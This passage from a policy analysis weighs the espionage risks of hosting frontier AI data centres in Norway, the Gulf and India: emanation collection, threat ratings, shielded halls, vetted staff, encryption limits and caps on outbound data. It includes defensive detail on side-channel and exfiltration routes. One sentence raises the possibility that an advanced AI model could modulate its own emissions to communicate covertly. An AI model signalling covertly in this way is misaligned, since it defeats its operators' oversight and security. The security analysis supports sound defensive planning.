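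Saudi Arabia gets the same range, but on less evidence. There is no comparable public report of a foreign military presence, and the US government still reviews chip exports to the kingdom. A site at Oxagon would also be far from the embassies in Riyadh. But the state backs Humain and controls the main electricity and telecommunications companies, so a tenant would have few parties independent of the state to turn to.

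Norway is the only one of the four countries that seems able to get a low rating. It helped found NATO, and it would risk a great deal by spying on an American tenant. The Narvik site is privately owned, but its power and telecom lines are less independent of the state than that suggests, because the state owns the national grid company and just over half of Telenor. Norway's rating could be as high as medium, mainly because Russia shares a border with it and has military reasons to watch the north.

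India is hard to rate. It is a US partner but not a treaty ally, and it has large intelligence services of its own. It has also bought Russian weapons for decades, which gives Russian officials and technicians reasons to visit. Google's planned hub is in Visakhapatnam, the headquarters of the Indian navy's Eastern Command, so foreign intelligence services probably already take an interest in the city. Google's partners there are private companies, but Washington has no publicly known leverage over India as direct as G42's April 2027 deadline.

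All of these ranges depend on the NSA's definition of "low", which is still blacked out. If the definition requires only that the host would suffer serious consequences if it were caught targeting the site, both Norway and the Gulf states might qualify. That test would be lenient because it ignores intelligence services from third countries. If the definition instead requires that no capable intelligence service operates in the country, even Norway would probably fail.

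### Whether a close ally can be low

The best argument that a foreign site could be rated low is that NSTISSC, a US government committee, wrote specific review rules for facilities in low threat environments outside the United States. It probably would not have done so if it expected no such facilities to exist. Sites in closely allied countries are the obvious candidates.

Nobody prominent has explicitly applied this argument to an AI campus. Patel and his co-authors, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, come closest. They argue that the Gulf deals raise real concerns "but none that the US can't address". They consider side-channel attacks, which include collecting emanations, "harder but still manageable" if the countermeasures are in place before the racks start running.

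That claim is about managing risk. It could be true even in a high-threat environment, so it does not show that the UAE is a low-threat one. One safeguard that Patel and colleagues propose could also backfire. They want operators to work continually with American and Emirati intelligence agencies on defences against insiders. This would help against insiders recruited by a third country, but the host's intelligence service would also learn which defences the tenant had.

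Critics of the argument from alliance usually reply that friendly governments have interests of their own. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that even close allies may have independent legal and intelligence frameworks that do not always match American interests. Relations can also change during the life of a data center, and the NSA can revise a rating faster than a company can move a gigawatt of computing.

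There is also no public evidence of how well low ratings have worked. *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memo (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), reports that Congress's auditors reviewed the Defense Department's TEMPEST programme in 1986 and have not reviewed any agency's programme since. The 1986 review does not appear to have tested whether the countermeasures worked.

A close ally such as Norway could therefore plausibly be rated low, but an operator would be unwise to assume that a low rating means a site is safe. An owner that treated its model weights as top secret would still need a CTTA to review a site there.

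### Whether frontier weights rule out a low rating

No prominent author seems to defend outright the more pessimistic view that every foreign site must be rated above low for frontier weights because stealing them may be worth a diplomatic crisis. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, say that tampering is much easier overseas, away from American oversight, but still want the United States to support secure data-centre hubs abroad. Brookings says that the risks do not necessarily make foreign hosting unacceptable.

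The reasoning is still worth testing. Leaving aside the cost of the operation, a government that cared only about expected gains would collect if

$$pV > qC,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ the value of what it would get, $q$ the chance of discovery and $C$ the cost of discovery. Suppose the weights are worth $10 billion to the collector and discovery would cost it $5 billion. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and a 1 in 100 chance of discovery, it would expect to gain $10 million and lose $50 million, so it should hold back.

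If the chance of success rose to 1 in 100, the expected gain would be $100 million and the operation would be worthwhile. It would also be worthwhile at the original odds of success if the chance of discovery fell to 1 in 10,000, perhaps because the host was collecting from a building it already controlled. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a high value alone does not make an operation worthwhile. The published experiments suggest that $p$ is extremely small for a full set of frontier weights, though it may be larger for an encryption key.

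Annex C gives this view some support. Its list of possible collectors includes allies such as France, which suggests that in 1995 the NSA worried about even friendly countries collecting emanations. But France's inclusion does not show that the NSA rated the threat in Paris medium or high.

The pessimistic view also misplaces the value of the weights, which belongs in the CTTA's review of the facility. That review also considers how long the information stays valuable. Frontier models usually have successors within months, so their weights would lose value fairly quickly. A model able to automate AI research could be an exception, since a thief could use even a few months of access to build something better. Thiergart and colleagues treat that case as a primary reason for the SL5 standard.

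One version of the argument survives these objections, because a campus can raise the threat around it. Intelligence services have little to collect in a quiet town until a gigawatt of American computing gives them a reason to rent the building next door. The threat at a site might therefore be low when construction begins but no longer low when the machines start up.

### Whether emanations should decide where to build

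The third view is that all of this matters little, because spies have easier options. Jaikaran and Benson say that ordinary cyberattacks give attackers direct access to data, which removes the need to collect it indirectly "except in the most unique circumstances". They add that cloud computing has incidentally reduced the problem, because thousands of machines running at once mask one another's signals and data centres tend to be hardened and set back from their neighbours.

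RAND's 2024 report on model weights says many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through side channels, because the files are so large and the channels so slow. It also quotes an expert who said that classified networks meant to have no outside connection make one by accident about 300 times a year. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither existing data centres nor the AI companies could stop a nation-state from stealing weights. If so, a foreign service would not need to place equipment near a campus to steal them.

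Shah and Feldman describe an even simpler route, in which another tenant or a technician could plant a device near the racks or swap a component for an altered one. They report that more than 90 percent of public data centres worldwide rent space to several companies in the same building, and that short-term local contractors often maintain the servers.

But Jaikaran and Benson also say a foreign service may prefer to collect emanations in some situations, because it can do so passively, without putting malware on a device and risking detection. They say a well-aimed antenna can work from up to a mile away if there is little interference, though this figure is for devices in general, not data halls. A mile is less than the 2.5 kilometres from the centre of the UAE-US AI Campus to the fence, but that range would cover a hall on its own 200-megawatt plot.

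An attacker can also combine routes, stealing the encrypted weights over the network and recovering the key from emanations. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. They attacked ordinary computers, not AI accelerators, but the experiment shows that inexpensive equipment can be enough to collect a small secret such as a key.

The easier routes may also close. If a company disconnects its most valuable machines from the internet and vets everyone who enters, emanations become a larger share of the remaining risk. That is presumably why the SL5 draft treats emanations as a serious risk, while most commercial data centre operators do not.

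For most companies today, this third view is right about priorities, and emanations alone should rarely decide between two countries. But a poor score in the trial rating is also a warning about other attacks. A host that controls the landlord and the power supply, and can keep Americans out of the neighboring building, is as well placed to get a technician into the data hall as to put a receiver outside it.

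### What AI security proposals say about foreign sites

None of the main recent proposals for top-level AI security bans foreign sites, but the SL5 draft requires protection against emanations, the signals that leak from equipment. It requires shielded rooms, filtered power, wired-only equipment, and shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

These requirements apply in every country. The SL5 draft has no equivalent of a threat environment, so a hall in Norway would need the same shielding as one in Abu Dhabi. This avoids the problem of secret ratings, but it means spending as much on a safe location as on a dangerous one. Thiergart and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to classify TEMPEST zones, whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels, and how to vet staff at international offices. They also ask whether a company's approval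 of its own building offers real assurance compared with government accreditation.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that only run trained models. They would use one-way data links and fixed software, and RAND says companies could build them now with proven technology. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the limits on connections and access make them unsuitable for general use. Its summary of the design does not cover foreign siting or emanations.

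According to Shah and Feldman, a US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 limited where companies could store model weights and set safeguards for the data centres, including servers separate from other companies' data. They call the rule "effectively dead".

New standards could fill part of the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most widely used security standards were not designed to protect AI training. A July 2026 workshop agenda published by the US standards agency, NIST (2026), lists the SL5 draft, a less demanding SL3 standard from RAND, and a framework from the government's AI standards centre. NIST's own draft guideline on data-centre security is voluntary for companies.

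*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests that governments could make such a standard binding by writing it into export conditions. The paper also lists hardening AI chips against side-channel attacks as a research priority. If the Commerce Department adopted a standard that covered emanations, it could ask G42 to meet that standard without revealing the UAE's threat rating.

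Brookings plans to compare workloads and jurisdictions over the nine months from August 2026. It asks which assets can go to which countries and under what conditions, which is more useful than asking whether a country is generally safe. Until someone answers the first question, operators have to set their own limits.

### Shielding and staffing an inner hall

If a site's rating is not low, the most direct protection is a small shielded hall inside the larger one. The shielded hall would hold the most valuable models and the encryption keys, and the rest of the campus could follow ordinary commercial rules.

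A 100-decibel shield cuts signal power by a factor of 10 billion. In free space, a collector would have to move 100,000 times farther away for the signal to weaken that much. A receiver that works at 6 metres from a bare machine would, in principle, have to get within a fraction of a millimetre of a shielded one, which is impossible in practice. Empty desert around a site cannot provide as much protection, and the shield works whoever owns the land outside.

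The shield can still leak at any door, cable or coolant pipe, and maintenance can spoil a good seal, so the operator has to test the room regularly. The specification only covers frequencies from 1 kilohertz up, so the shield would not hide the slow changes in power draw that reveal when jobs start and stop.

If the operator shielded 100 of the 2,000 racks in the 200-megawatt hall described earlier, the inner hall would draw 10 megawatts and cover about 1,000 square metres. Building it would cost about $4 million to $11 million at the average SCIF costs quoted earlier, although 100-decibel racks would probably add to that. The greater drawback is that the protected models could use only 5 percent of the machines. That might be enough for a government customer, but not for a popular public service or a large training run.

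Shielding also protects against deliberate signals. Malicious software on a computer with no network connection can turn the machine's parts into a crude transmitter. RAND cites demonstrations in which a memory bus produced a Wi-Fi signal and a disk cable broadcast at 6 gigahertz. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility that an advanced AI model could vary its own emissions to communicate covertly. A shielded rack blocks these signals even if nobody has discovered the software.

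The operator could staff the inner hall entirely with citizens of its home country. The SL5 draft requires two people with the highest level of vetting to be present at all times, and a constant escort for everyone else, including equipment suppliers. Keeping two people there around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or about 10 full-time staff after allowing for leave. If the hall needed two more pairs as escorts, the total would be about 30. That is affordable, but the host country issues the visas and could refuse or delay them.

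Nationality is also an imperfect test of loyalty. Private companies cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues say that operators may need government help to vet staff well enough. Employees posted abroad are easier for the host country to reach. RAND notes that states often access people's devices at airports and capable intelligence services can do the same in hotel rooms. An American engineer living in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would pass through such places regularly.

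Agreements with the host country already govern construction on American military projects abroad, and DoD (2023) tells its teams to follow whichever rule is strictest. A private company has no such agreement unless it or its government negotiates one, so local law could determine which workers may build the shield.

### Keeping the most valuable weights at home

The surest way to protect weights from a foreign collector is not to send them abroad. Brookings notes that training depends far less on location than serving users does, so a company could train its best models in the United States and serve finished ones from foreign sites.

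The main drawback of keeping all training in the United States is limited access to power, which may force a company to wait longer or build smaller. According to Brookings, grid connections in parts of the country can take years, and some counties have stopped new data centres, although the United States still connects new sites faster than most countries. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 22 American locations, mostly Energy Department land, and found that the majority had only moderate potential.

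It could also serve the best models from home. The usual objection is delay, but distance adds less of it than people might expect. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometres from Virginia, and light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a question and its answer would spend at least

$$\frac{2 \times 11{,}000}{200{,}000} = 0.11 \text{ seconds}$$

in transit. Real cables take longer routes, so the delay might be twice that. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer would barely notice. It would matter more for live speech, or for software that sends the model hundreds of requests in a row.

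Local rules may be a bigger obstacle than physical limits. Some customers, including governments, want their data processed inside the country. The host country may also object if it paid for a campus but the best models were running in Virginia.

Keeping the weights at home does not protect the know-how behind them. In its work on algorithmic insights, RAND notes that a company can gather its weights in a few secure places, while the know-how is spread across code and people. Engineers who travel to set up a foreign site take some of it with them.

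### Serving only weaker models abroad

A compromise is to send weaker models abroad and keep the strongest at home. A company using the SL5 draft already has to decide which models are capable enough to need top-level protection, and the same threshold could determine which weights may leave the country. The company could also keep each new model at home for a fixed period, such as six months, and send it abroad once a successor had made it less valuable.

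This costs the company money if foreign customers will pay only for the best model, or if a rival offers them its own. It also gives the company an incentive to set the threshold high. A published rule, or one that a government approved, would be harder to interpret loosely than an internal decision made just before a product launch.

What counts as a "weaker" model also changes over time. A model that is ordinary by the time it goes abroad may still be more capable than anything the host or a third country has. Companies often build smaller models by training them on the output of larger ones, so a stolen small model could reveal something about the larger model kept at home. Losing the small model would still be much less serious than losing the frontier weights.

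For the Gulf campuses, this compromise is probably the most practical option, because it keeps most of the machines useful without relying on the host. It suits the serving role that OpenAI and the Commerce Department have described for Stargate UAE. The SL5 draft also supports it, because it allows no outside network connection to protected machines, so a hall that answered questions from the public could not meet that requirement for the models it served.

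### Why encryption does not remove emanations

Encryption helps protect stored files and data moving between chips, though perhaps not enough to make all of this unnecessary. Jaikaran and Benson explain that someone who picks up signals from an encrypted cable recovers scrambled text instead of the original.

Encrypted memory and links protect data on its way to the processor but not during the calculation, because a chip normally has to decrypt weights before it can multiply them. The decrypted numbers then affect the current in the circuits, and those changes in current produce the emanations. The decryption step can also leak, and that leak may reveal the key.

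Current chips do not close this gap. Nvidia and others sell "confidential computing" features that keep the host machine's software from reading the data an accelerator is processing. Thiergart and colleagues note that the commercial threat models for these features exclude physical attacks. The makers therefore do not promise buyers protection against a collector in the next building.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it. Jaikaran and Benson mention it as a possible defence but warn of the computation it requires, which at present is far too much for a frontier model.

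A limit on outgoing data does more to make a stolen key useless, because the thief also needs a copy of the encrypted weights. Patel and colleagues put the size of the weights at only a few terabytes. The SL5 draft would cap how fast data can leave the protected machines, using hardware that software cannot override. At 1 megabit a second, copying out 2 terabytes would take about 185 days.

The same cap would also limit how many people the site could serve. At about 4 bytes for each token (a short piece of text) and 50 tokens a second for each user, 1 megabit a second could carry answers to about 600 people at once. Serving 100,000 people at once would take 160 megabits a second, and at that rate someone could copy out the weights in 28 hours. A tight cap would therefore suit a research team or a government office, but a public service in the Gulf would need a much looser one.
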